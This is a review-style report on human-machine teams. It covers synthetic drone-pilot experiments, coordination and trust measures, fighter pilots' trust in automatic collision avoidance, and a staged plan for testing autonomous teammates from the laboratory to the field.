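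Thirty teams took part, ten in each of three conditions. Only the pilot differed between conditions, and students filled the other seats in every team. In the synthetic condition, the software flew the aircraft. In the control condition, the pilot was a student as inexperienced as the others. In the experimenter condition, the pilot was a trained researcher who asked scripted questions to make sure information reached the right person in time.

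| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

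In Cooke and colleagues' study, teams with the software pilot scored about as well as all-novice teams, and the 44-point difference could be due to chance. The mission score gives the most weight to the rate of good photographs, but also deducts points for missed targets and for time spent with a warning or alarm showing. Cooke and colleagues do not report how many targets each kind of team photographed.

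However, they were less efficient at individual targets. The efficiency score starts at 1,000 and loses one point for each second near the target and 200 for a bad or missing photograph. The 46-point gap between software and novice pilots therefore equals 46 extra seconds per target, or one more failed photograph for about every four targets.

In 120 test runs before it worked with people, the software had simple programs as its crewmates. It averaged 889 as a pilot, well above the human average of about 767, and a buyer who saw only that score would have expected an excellent teammate. With human crewmates, it averaged 608.

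The software also stopped responding to its crew in four missions, about 8% of those it flew. The researchers treated the scores from these missions as missing data and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for comparing how the teams coordinated when the software worked, but it makes the averages a poor guide to reliability. Someone deciding whether to deploy the software should count these missions as failures.

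#### Sending information before anyone asks

Team members "pull" information when they have to ask a colleague for it, rather than having it pushed to them. Teams usually push more and pull less as they gain experience. In the control teams, questions about what others were doing fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth. In the experimenter teams, they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. In the teams with the software pilot, they stayed almost level, at 5.5 and 5.8.

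Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic teams asked for information (pulled) more than they volunteered it (pushed). Their counts support a narrower conclusion, because these teams asked the fewest questions at both the start and the end. They differed from the other teams in sending the fewest status updates, repeating more requests and not changing with practice.

### Roadblocks

To test how the teams handled surprises, the researchers inserted "roadblocks" into the missions. One kind was a new target that appeared partway through, so the navigator, pilot and photographer had to repeat their three exchanges for it. Earlier missions in the same simulator also included a target disguised as a hazard and a break in communication between two members.

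The team received a 1 for each roadblock it overcame and a 0 for each one it didn't. The odds of success were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. If the novice teams had overcome half of their roadblocks, the expert teams would have overcome about 81% and the synthetic teams about 38%. The difference between the synthetic and novice teams was not statistically significant.

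Roadblocks appeared when the aircraft reached certain points, so faster teams faced more of them. A simple count of successes would have reflected speed as well as the ability to adapt, so the researchers compared teams' success on the roadblocks each one met.

A roadblock also has to be noticeable. In an earlier experiment, participants mostly overlooked breaks in the text chat because people expect to wait for a reply to a typed message, so the researchers had to discard that measure. Before scoring a crew's response to a problem in a field exercise, observers should likewise check that the crew could have detected it.

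Lematta (2019) examined a later experiment in which failures occurred throughout ten missions. In some, the automation failed, for example by displaying wrong information. In others, the pilot behaved incorrectly. A trained person played the pilot as if it were software. With practice, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the pilot's. Experience with faulty instruments may therefore not prepare a crew to handle an autonomous teammate's failures.

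### The coordination score

*Team coordination dynamics*, the paper that introduced the coordination score, proposed it as a way to follow moment-to-moment changes that an average would hide. Researchers calculate it for each target from the times of the three exchanges:

κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N)

Here I is the time when the navigator gives the information, N is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F is when the photographer gives feedback. The numerator is the time from information to feedback, and the denominator is the time from negotiation to feedback.

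Suppose the navigator sends the information at 60 seconds, the others negotiate at 120 seconds, and the photographer confirms the picture at 180 seconds. The score is (180 − 60) ÷ (180 − 120) = 2. If they wait until 150 seconds to negotiate, the score rises to 120 ÷ 30 = 4. If they negotiate at 40 seconds, before they have the navigator's information, it falls to 120 ÷ 140, or about 0.86.

A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should. But a higher score isn't necessarily better, since a score of 4 can mean either that the navigator was early or that the negotiation was late. The score also doesn't measure speed. A team that took twice as long on every step in the first example would still score 2, so a reader also needs the original times.

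The means of communication also affects coordination scores. Cooke and colleagues compared ten teams that spoke over an intercom with ten that typed. Typed messages waited an average of 10.5 seconds before the recipient opened them, and the typing teams had lower coordination scores, although their performance was not significantly worse. Coordination scores from a text-chat experiment therefore cannot serve as a standard for a crew that talks by radio.

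Researchers are often more interested in how the score changes from one target to the next. *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics* (Gorman and Wiltshire, 2022) describes all-human drone crews that returned after a break, some with their old crewmates and some with new ones. Coordination was more stable in the reshuffled crews, and greater stability predicted success with new problems. Demir's 2017 doctoral thesis on teams with machines found instead that the best-performing teams combined moderate stability with flexibility.

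Both findings could be right if stability helps only up to a point. Novice human crews tend to be unstable and could benefit from a more regular routine, whereas crews with the software pilot were already too regular.

### Why the teams were rigid

A rigid team hardly changes how it works when the situation changes. According to *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, synthetic teams reorganized their communication, their use of the controls and the aircraft's movements less than expert-led teams did. Control teams changed how they used the controls and flew the aircraft, but hardly reorganized their communication. Only the expert-led teams reorganized all three, and they overcame the most roadblocks. Part of the regularity in the synthetic teams came from minutes in which nobody sent a message.

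The software pilot's limited language is one likely cause. Participants had to write to it in full sentences based on templates, and it would probably not have recognized "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". The navigator also had to put everything about a target into one message, because if the photographer's request for more altitude arrived between two halves of that message, the pilot could apply it to the wrong target. These rules made communication more reliable but probably discouraged quick warnings and improvised questions.

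Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the software also had little knowledge of its crewmates' jobs, so it could request what it needed but not anticipate their needs. The expert pilots used a script and still led the best teams, which suggests that well-timed messages matter more than varied ones. However, these pilots could understand any reply, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of language.

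People's expectations could also have made the teams rigid. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe an experiment in which every pilot was human, but some teams were told that theirs was synthetic. Cooke and colleagues report that these teams scored nearly the same as the rest, 256 against 259. The teams that were told their pilot was synthetic made 696 suggestions and the others 511, a difference the researchers interpret as a greater need to control a machine.

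This is weak evidence, since the difference in suggestions was not statistically significant. When asked afterwards, 90% of the people told that the pilot was synthetic said they had suspected it was human, although the question may have prompted that answer.

None of these experiments shows how much of the rigidity came from language. Researchers could find out by adding human pilots limited to the software's templates. If their teams became just as rigid, limited language would be enough to explain the result. If the teams adapted well, the cause would more likely be the software's poor grasp of what others needed.

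#### What language models could change

Current language models can easily interpret the abbreviations and misspellings that confused the software pilot, so a new version would probably not need templates. This would remove one cause of rigidity but not necessarily the others, and a fluent model may still wait for the navigator to ask before it reports a change of course.

A system can also be fluent in ordinary English without being fluent in the language of a profession. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* quotes a developer as saying that commercial language models don't use the same language as Air Force pilots. He also expects the models' false statements and biases to make pilots slower to adopt the system.

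Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) argue that most earlier tests of teams of language-model agents were small or simple, or gave every agent a full view of the situation. They built a more complex test, *CREW-Wildfire*, to measure how large groups of these agents coordinate. Good results would show only that the agents can work with one another, as with the fighter drones that flew in formation.

A direct repetition of the drone experiment would replace the 2016 software with a language-model pilot and keep the novice and expert conditions. It would have to count status updates and repeated requests as well as photographs, because the 2016 software matched novices on the mission score despite communicating poorly. The finding of rigidity applies to that older software and may not hold for a language model, though better language has not necessarily solved the problem.

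### Familiarizing a crew with its machine

Crews can also coordinate better by learning how a machine behaves. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of introducing people to a software teammate. Each of 60 participants flew one aircraft in a simple computer game while the software flew another. Each pair had to identify targets and then the weapons that some targets carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the software's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

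Twenty people read a six-page document about the software, and 20 others flew a practice round with it. The remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The three groups had similar average scores, between 1,275 and 1,295 points, but familiarization changed how people divided the work. Both familiarized groups were quicker to send the software after the weapons, which made good use of its tougher aircraft. The control group began to discover this on its own, and by the last two rounds the groups were using similar strategies.

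People who read the document adopted the strategy fastest, but many left all the dangerous work to the software and so missed the bonus for finishing early. Eight of them also said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who practiced were more willing to let the software choose its own targets, but they reported more effort and frustration.

Participants most valued knowing how the software chose its next move and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found its formulas too complicated to use during the game. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment freely.

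The study is meant to inform dangerous work, but it is only indirect evidence about professional crews, because the participants were university students and staff who played video games and the software followed fixed rules. Still, a method that only speeds up learning could matter more in the field, because a flight crew that is slow to discover a machine's weakness could lose an aircraft, whereas a player who needs two rounds to discover it only loses points.

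Familiarization can also continue after a mission. MIT Lincoln Laboratory began to develop debriefings between people and AI after its researchers met a unit that flies MQ-9 Reaper drones and learned that pilots use debriefings to build relationships and improve teamwork. If a machine could explain why it changed course, the crew could correct their expectations of it before the next flight. Researchers could test this by checking whether debriefed crews send the machine more timely information on that flight.

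### Measuring coordination during real work

Studies of professionals suggest that experience shows in how teams talk. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* compares two medical teams during a simulated procedure, using software that measures how closely remarks are related in meaning. The experienced team's remarks stayed related over longer stretches of conversation than the novice team's. The comparison included only one team of each kind, so the difference could have had other causes. In drone crews, these long-range links strengthened over four missions and weakened in the fifth, when the workload increased, so a sudden weakening might be a sign of strain.

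The same paper describes research that recorded the speech and brain activity of submarine crews. In novice crews, communication and brain activity changed at the same time, while in experienced crews communication tended to change first. This difference may help explain how crews develop. Electrodes would be impractical in many jobs, but speech could be recorded in many control rooms and cockpits.

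Measures differ in how much they interfere with the work:

| Measure | What researchers need | Suitable during real work? |
|---|---|---|
| Times of information, negotiation and feedback | A message log and a known sequence of steps | Yes, if the work has such a sequence |
| Information handoffs | A record of who needed what, and when they received it | Yes |
| Status updates and repeated requests | A transcript or a trained observer | Yes |
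| Response to a surprise | A record of the event and what the crew did | Yes, but staged surprises belong in exercises |
| Questions about the current situation | Pauses in the task | No; Bowers and colleagues stopped their game to ask them |
| Brain activity | Electrodes on each member | Rarely |

A handoff succeeds when one team member passes important information to another who needs it. Josten cites evidence that the rate of successful handoffs correlates strongly with situation awareness and mission success. The number of messages alone is not evidence of good coordination, because a message may contain nothing useful or the recipient may ignore it. In the drone experiment with human pilots, teams that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower, although with only 20 teams this could be due to chance.

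Observers also agree more on specific behaviors than on overall quality. When two researchers rated the teamwork in the main drone experiment, their agreement was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement rose to 0.77 when they recorded behaviors such as status updates and repeated requests. A hospital or squadron would do better to have observers count repeated requests than rate teamwork from 1 to 5.

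In some settings, such as an operating room, a message log can miss a great deal, including glances and changes of posture that an observer or a video would have to capture. Gorman and Wiltshire also argue that coordination in real settings changes continuously. Researchers should therefore not treat every departure from a crew's usual pattern as an error, since the crew may be adapting to a new situation.

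### Signs of failing coordination

An observer does not need a formula to notice many of the problems in these experiments:

- Someone asks for the same information or action more than once.
- A question goes unanswered while several unrelated messages pass.
- Two members' messages cross, as when the pilot asks for the next target just as the navigator sends it.
- Information arrives after the person who needed it has already acted.
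- Members keep asking about one another's status after several missions together, and few offer updates unasked.
- Someone neglects their own job to direct the machine. Seven of the 60 players in Bowers and colleagues' study did this, and some took heavy damage or failed the round.
- The crew keeps to its routine after something unexpected has happened.

A crew may ask few questions because its members are practiced and already have the information they need, or because nobody has noticed a problem. An observer can distinguish these cases by picking the next decision and checking whether the person making it had the necessary information in time.

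## Trust in the laboratory and in the field

Researchers cannot directly observe how much a pilot or surgeon trusts a machine, so they infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. They also need to know when the machine was right, because the aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability in the current conditions.

### Questionnaires, behavior and bodily signals

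The standard questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI systems and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. However, a high score alone cannot show whether the system deserves that trust, and people who intend to rely on a system may not do so.

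Questionnaires are also hard to time. One given after a mission misses the moments when trust rose or fell, while one given during the mission distracts people from their work.

Researchers can instead record how often people accept, check or override a machine's advice. This does not interrupt anyone, but it leaves the reason unclear. A person may follow advice because they trust it, because they had already reached the same conclusion, or because they are too busy to check. One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. It suits a single decision, such as a diagnosis, better than the control of a surgical camera, which moves all the time.

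Researchers also use games with money at stake to measure trust through behavior. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, exchangeable for cash, and chose how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. Sending more points counted as greater trust, but participants might also have sent more because they liked gambling.

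People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. A junior surgeon might likewise consult a machine to avoid bothering a senior colleague whose judgment they trust more.

Sensors can record heart rate, sweating, eye movements and brain activity continuously, without anyone having to answer questions. But a racing heart can also be a sign of effort or fear. Researchers still need people's own ratings to learn which signals accompany trust, so the weaknesses of those ratings carry over to any model of the signals.

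### When reliability falls and habits stay the same

Suppose an agent gives advice in 100 laboratory cases and is right in 80. Its human partner follows 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Two rates describe the partner's mistakes:

wrongful reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

wrongful rejection = correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

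Now suppose that smoke or poor light reduces the agent's reliability to 60% in the field, and the partner keeps the same habits:

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 76 | 57 |
| Correct advice rejected | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 12 |
| All advice followed | 90 | 85 |

The partner now follows wrong advice in 28 cases, twice as many as before, and the share of followed advice that was wrong has risen from about 16% to 33%. Counting only how often the partner followed the agent would show a small change, from 90 cases to 85.

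The partner might become more careful after noticing the errors, but a person who accepts 70% of wrong advice is missing most of them, and unfamiliar conditions can produce errors that are harder to spot.

Planners should allow for people trusting machines too little as well as too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found wrongful rejection to be more common than wrongful reliance. The consequences of each error also depend on the job. A pilot who follows a false collision warning might make one unnecessary maneuver, while rejecting a correct warning could be fatal. Little of this research measures how often professionals make either error, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

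### Rank, human likeness and blame

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) tested whether an agent's appearance and military rank affect how people treat it. Thirty-one people recruited through Facebook played 24 rounds of a simple air-traffic game. In each round, they had 40 seconds to guide aircraft around a danger zone to a landing strip while an agent suggested routes.

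Each participant held a rank of two stars and worked with six agents. Three had human-like faces and a recorded voice, and three looked like machines and were silent. Within each group, one agent wore one star, one wore two and one wore three. All six had error rates of 10% false positives and 10% false negatives. Accepting a suggestion counted as trust, while rejecting it, ignoring it or steering by hand counted as a lack of trust.

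Participants were more likely to accept suggestions from one-star agents than from three-star agents, with odds 1.56 times as high. If they accepted 30% of a three-star agent's suggestions, they would accept about 40% of a one-star agent's. They were less likely to accept suggestions from machine-like agents than from human-like ones, with odds 0.68 times as high. After each round, participants rated the agent's blame for errors on a seven-point scale. They blamed the three-star human-like agent more than the one-star version, by 0.62 points overall and 0.92 in hard rounds.

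Gall and Stanton conclude that a human-like agent of lower rank is best for trust and people's sense of responsibility. But the results on rank are doubtful, because participants rated all six agents about equally as leaders or followers, with averages between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. The researchers suggest that this question measured how the agents performed rather than the rank shown by their stars. The human-like agents also had different hair and eyes, which could have affected the answers.

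Acceptance of suggestions is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a player with up to eight aircraft to guide in 40 seconds may have ignored a suggestion for lack of time. Players accepted 1,688 of 8,195 suggestions, about a fifth, and were less likely to accept them in hard rounds.

Even if the effects are real, the higher trust in this experiment did not reflect better advice. The agents were equally accurate, so a person with calibrated trust would have accepted their suggestions equally often. A designer who used a friendly face to raise acceptance would change people's habits without improving the advice. The effect may also depend on where people live. An earlier experiment with the same game found that human likeness had no significant effect on trust, and *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* found that its effects differed between countries.

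### Inferring trust from the body

Two studies from 2025 tried to estimate trust from moment to moment. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Each person came to the laboratory on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. Two versions were right 67% of the time and the other two 84%. The task paused every 45 seconds so that participants could rate their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings.

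Six kinds of sensors monitored participants' heart activity, breathing, skin, eyes, and the electrical activity and oxygen supply of their brains. The researchers combined these signals with mouse clicks, personality scores and other background information. They fitted a model to five-sixths of the trials and tested it on the rest, where it explained about 64% of the variation in ratings and was typically off by 13% of the scale.

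However, the unseen trials came from the same people on the same days as the trials used to build the model. When the researchers held out all of a person's data, the predictions got worse because people differed so much. The model used 320 predictors on average, and with only 12 participants it could easily pick up patterns that do not apply to other people. It was also less accurate for people whose trust swung sharply, although a sudden loss of trust is what a supervisor would most want to detect.

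Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, used only electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Ten students spent about an hour watching a simulated robotic arm, supposedly on the International Space Station, place colored cubes on a rack. The arm's accuracy varied between 90% and 30%. Students moved a slider whenever their trust changed, between 66 and 281 times each.

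The researchers compared how well signal strength in each brain region and synchronization between regions predicted students' trust. Synchronization usually predicted it better, but the improvement ranged from a few percent for some students to more than 50 percent for one. The improvement tended to be smallest for students who changed their ratings most often and most sharply.

Bales and colleagues built a separate model for each student and tested it on a random tenth of that student's own data, so the study did not test whether a model would work on someone new. A test rating could also come from only moments before or after a rating used to build the model, which makes it easier to predict than a rating from another day.

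A squadron using either method would therefore have to collect ratings from each pilot first, and perhaps again as the pilot gained experience. The pilots would also have to accept the equipment. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that wearing all six kinds of sensors at work is unrealistic and suggest that one or two might be enough.

### Fighter pilots and automatic collision avoidance

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is fixed automation rather than a teammate, but pilots must still trust it a great deal because it takes control of the aircraft from them, and they can switch it off.

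Two papers describe the same group of 15 experimental test pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) draws on surveys, interviews, and visits to air bases, test missions and social gatherings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) focuses on what made the pilots trust the system.

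The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. To find out what pilots would consider too early, the developers had them fly toward terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit and rate their anxiety. The system waits until 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash, and pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have. They also valued its reliability, its familiar maneuver and a pair of arrows on the display that move together as the system prepares to act.

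#### Experience and reputation

Eleven pilots graphed their initial and later trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most began with too little trust and ended slightly below the line where trust matches capability. Koltai and colleagues link this caution partly to test-pilot training, which teaches healthy skepticism. However, the graph relies on the pilots' memory and on their own judgments of both their trust and the system's capability.

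Trust also depended on other people. Pilots who respected the engineers trusted the system more before they had flown with it, and pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Rumors reduced trust. Some people cited crashes as evidence that the system did not work, although the aircraft that crashed did not have it. A laboratory participant using a machine for the first time has no such colleagues to influence their trust.

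These pilots had taken part in the system's development, so they may have liked it more than other pilots would. The Air Force began fitting the system to operational aircraft in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year study to follow trust among operational pilots, with visits to air bases and a large survey.

#### Rescued colleagues

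By February 2015, the system had been credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria. It also pulled up an aircraft after a trainee pilot from an allied country lost consciousness under high g-forces. He later met the squadron that had tested the system, as Thuloweit reports in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 rescues.

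Few pilots ever trigger the system themselves, so a colleague's survival may be the strongest evidence they encounter. It is good evidence that the system can save a life. But a manufacturer's count of rescues omits unnecessary activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so pilots cannot use the count to judge how often to expect help.

Success can also lead to too much trust. Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how people fly, and one reported being more comfortable at lower altitudes. Some worried that pilots would use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go. If pilots take more risks because the system protects them, some of its safety benefit disappears.

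### Why an hour's rating may not predict months of reliance

A short laboratory session may include none of the failures that matter. Suppose a machine fails once in 200 uses and each participant uses it 20 times in an hour. About 90% of participants (0.995^20) would never see it fail before rating it. A crew that used it 20 times a day for 120 days would see about 12 failures. Researchers can make failures more common, but participants then learn to expect a less reliable machine than the one a crew would use.

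Reliance also depends on what is at stake at each moment. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examined about 200 hours of tests in which a small airplane taxied, took off, flew and landed by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings and estimated how much they trusted the airplane and how much trust they needed to let it continue. When they needed more trust than they had, a person took over.

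During taxiing, the crew needed little trust, but pilots sometimes steered by hand because they found the software's driving too gentle. On takeoff, the pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch. In level flight, trust grew gradually as the system flew more precisely than the pilot. The crew needed the most trust during landing. A single rating for the whole flight would have hidden these differences and would not have explained why a pilot took over on the taxiway.

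The evidence is limited because the crew estimated their trust afterwards, the tests were designed for another purpose, and several of the researchers work for Ribbit, the company that developed the system. The evidence is more useful for showing what affects reliance than for predicting how often a pilot will take over.

Familiarity, software updates and legal responsibility can also change how people use a machine over months of work. A trust rating given after an hour is best treated as a measure of first impressions. To predict later reliance, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record when they use the machine, override it or switch it off.

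### Repairing trust after an error

Trust can recover if a machine simply works well again. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose during the first interactions, fell after a malfunction and recovered with further use. Recovery may be harder in the field, where an error can be dangerous and people may switch the machine off. They would then miss the experiences of it working well that could restore their trust.

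A human-like appearance may reduce the damage that errors do to trust. Gall and Stanton describe an earlier experiment in which people looked for patterns with help from a computer, an avatar or a human agent. People trusted the more human-like helpers less at first, but errors reduced that trust less, and it was easier to repair. People also kept trusting these helpers when their help was poor, so a human-like appearance could keep people relying on a machine they should doubt.

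Professionals may want an explanation instead. In interviews for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, 14 US Air Force pilots compared their role to a parent's. They would feel responsible for a machine teammate that was still developing, so they might still trust it after it acted unethically. If it did the same once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted that they could. The pilots were predicting their reactions, which may differ after a real error.

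Explanations can also make people less careful. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which people who received explanations sometimes deferred to the AI without evaluating its suggestions. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to make reliance more appropriate helped in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

A repair should therefore restore trust only where the machine is reliable. When swollen bowel caused the autonomous camera to make a mistake in Gao and colleagues' pig operation, for example, the surgeon needed to know that unusual tissue could cause the same mistake again. Researchers could test such a warning on new cases, some with unusual tissue. In the example of 100 laboratory cases, a successful repair would lead the partner to follow fewer than 14 wrong recommendations while still rejecting no more than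 four correct ones. An apology that raised the partner's trust score would not make the team safer if the partner still followed all 14 wrong recommendations.

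## Testing in stages between laboratory and field

No single test can include everything that a laboratory task leaves out. If a developer moves a machine straight from a computer game to an operating room and it fails, the developer learns little, because too many conditions changed at once. Testers who add the features of field work a few at a time can see which one caused a problem and can make most of their mistakes where nobody gets hurt.

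The sequence below has five stages. Each has a stopping result, which is a result that would keep the machine from moving on to the next stage. Testers need to write it down before the stage begins, because by the end they will have spent money and have reasons to explain a bad result away. A stopping result should send the machine back to an earlier stage, but it does not have to end the project.

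| Stage | Question | Field features it adds | What to measure | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the existing team | What would the machine have to do, and for whom? | None, but it shows which ones matter | Who needs what and when, interruptions, improvised fixes | A simpler tool would do the job as well |
| Laboratory task | Can people and the machine coordinate? | One or two, such as a second machine or a broken link | Timing of information, wrong advice followed, correct advice rejected | People accept wrong advice about as often as correct advice |
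| High-fidelity simulation with professionals | Can experts notice and handle the machine's errors? | Expertise, rank, larger teams, staged stress | Errors caught, time to take over, results with and without the machine | Experts miss dangerous errors or do better without the machine |
| Supervised field trial | Does the team work in real surroundings? | Real surroundings and communications, other duties, some danger | Interventions and their causes, the whole team's results | A dangerous error that the supervisor could not correct in time |
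| Limited use with monitoring | Does it keep working? | Long shared history, changing membership, full legal responsibility | Failures, near misses and how often people switch the machine off | More failures or near misses than the agreed limit |

### Studying the existing team

The National Academies committee regards field observation and interviews as the best way to learn how a team divides its work and what situations can arise. Beede and colleagues, who studied the eye-disease software that failed in Thai clinics, recommended such research before and alongside technical tests. The committee contrasts that failure with the success of clinical software studied by Singer and colleagues, which developers built while repeatedly consulting users.

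Researchers can also join the team. KHG, a German nuclear emergency service, invited robotics researchers to train and serve as robot operators in an exercise described in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022). In KHG's missions, a small camera robot always follows the main robot so that the main robot's operator can see it from outside. Each robot in the exercise had its own operator. A laboratory task with one robot would omit this arrangement. The arrangement also suggests that an autonomous teammate could steer the camera robot, which would require anticipating the view the other operator will need, much as a surgeon's camera assistant does.

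### Laboratory tasks

A laboratory task can add one feature of the field and keep the rest constant. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people carried out two tasks with a robot. One imitated stocking a grocery store, using 3D-printed food. The other imitated preparing an injection for a critically ill patient while a timer ran, although nobody told participants to finish before it ended. If people give clearer instructions in the second task, the apparent stakes may be why, but testers would still have to check whether participants felt any urgency.

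Designing realistic tasks has become a research subject of its own. Chadha, Pischulti and colleagues (2026) addressed it in *Developing and Evaluating Ecologically Valid Study Tasks to Investigate Human-Robot Teaming*, at that year's conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI). As the title implies, researchers need to evaluate a task before using it to judge a machine. One simple check is to ask people who do the real work whether they recognize the decisions the task requires.

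More realism does not always make a study more trustworthy. At the same conference, Williams and Bejarano (2026) argued that experiments between the online study and the field deployment, a region they call the "Valley of Ontological Friction", face threats to validity that the two extremes do not. The imaginary injection may be an example. Participants have to decide whether to act like a nurse with a dying patient or a volunteer with a prop, and participants who decide differently are doing different tasks.

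### Simulation with professionals

Professionals are hard to recruit for experiments, and their work is hard to simulate in a few hours. Wong, Bennett and colleagues at a US Navy research center in San Diego describe these problems in *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*. They plan to test two prototypes. Show & Tell lets people in a command center control displays by speaking and gesturing. PADRE-UxS helps them plan missions for uncrewed vehicles by identifying constraints, proposing alternatives and explaining them.

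Wong and colleagues identify four obstacles and propose a way around each:

- Participants easily solve a scenario with little realism, but a realistic one may involve classified information, and realistic planning would take weeks. The Navy team proposes three versions: an unclassified disaster-relief mission, the defense of a base with real geography and hypothetical forces, and classified scenarios from Navy schools.
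- Few active-duty sailors are available. College students would therefore take part in large numbers, Navy civilians would add knowledge of the work, and sailors would test whether the promising results hold.
- Success depends on the commander's intent. A relief mission should hand out all the aid it has, while a force defending a base should not use up all its ammunition. Experts would set different measures for each scenario.
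- Most measures of teamwork rely on questionnaires. Since the Navy writes the software for both prototypes, the researchers can record screens, keystrokes, speech and messages instead.

Having the three groups of participants work at nearly the same time would save months, but using students to screen prototypes is risky. A planning aid that helps only people who know naval tactics could look useless to students, and the Navy might drop it before any sailor had tried it. The proposals are still plans, so they are evidence of what makes such experiments difficult, not of how well either prototype works.

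Medical training events give researchers another way to reach professionals. In *Help or Hindrance* (2025), 26 groups of three or four people worked in a laboratory with a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment. The researchers compared blinking lights with speech as ways to help people find items and remember medication. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), researchers took such a cart to a medical training event, where two physician assistants secretly controlled its lights and speech. The assistants' choices show what clinicians would want the robot to do, which engineers would otherwise have to guess.

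A simulation can also include the real machine's software. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes the Army's Wingman simulator, in which a crew works with a robotic vehicle's actual autonomy software on a virtual gunnery task. The crew therefore experiences the software's own mistakes, but not those caused by field conditions such as mud on a sensor.

#### The same task in virtual and real buildings

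*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave the same way in a simulation as in the place it copies. Twenty-eight people guarded computer servers in two campus buildings. Two robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when an intruder appeared. The servers also overheated unless someone vented them, so each person had to plan where to be. Half walked through the real buildings, and half moved through a digital copy on a screen. The copy reproduced the floor plans, the robots' patrols and each person's measured walking speed.

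The two groups had similar scores but worked differently. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, and one described the robots as "more like glorified security cameras". People in the virtual buildings patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants. They also reported more mental effort, while people in the real buildings reported more physical effort. Greater situation awareness was associated with better scores only in the virtual buildings.

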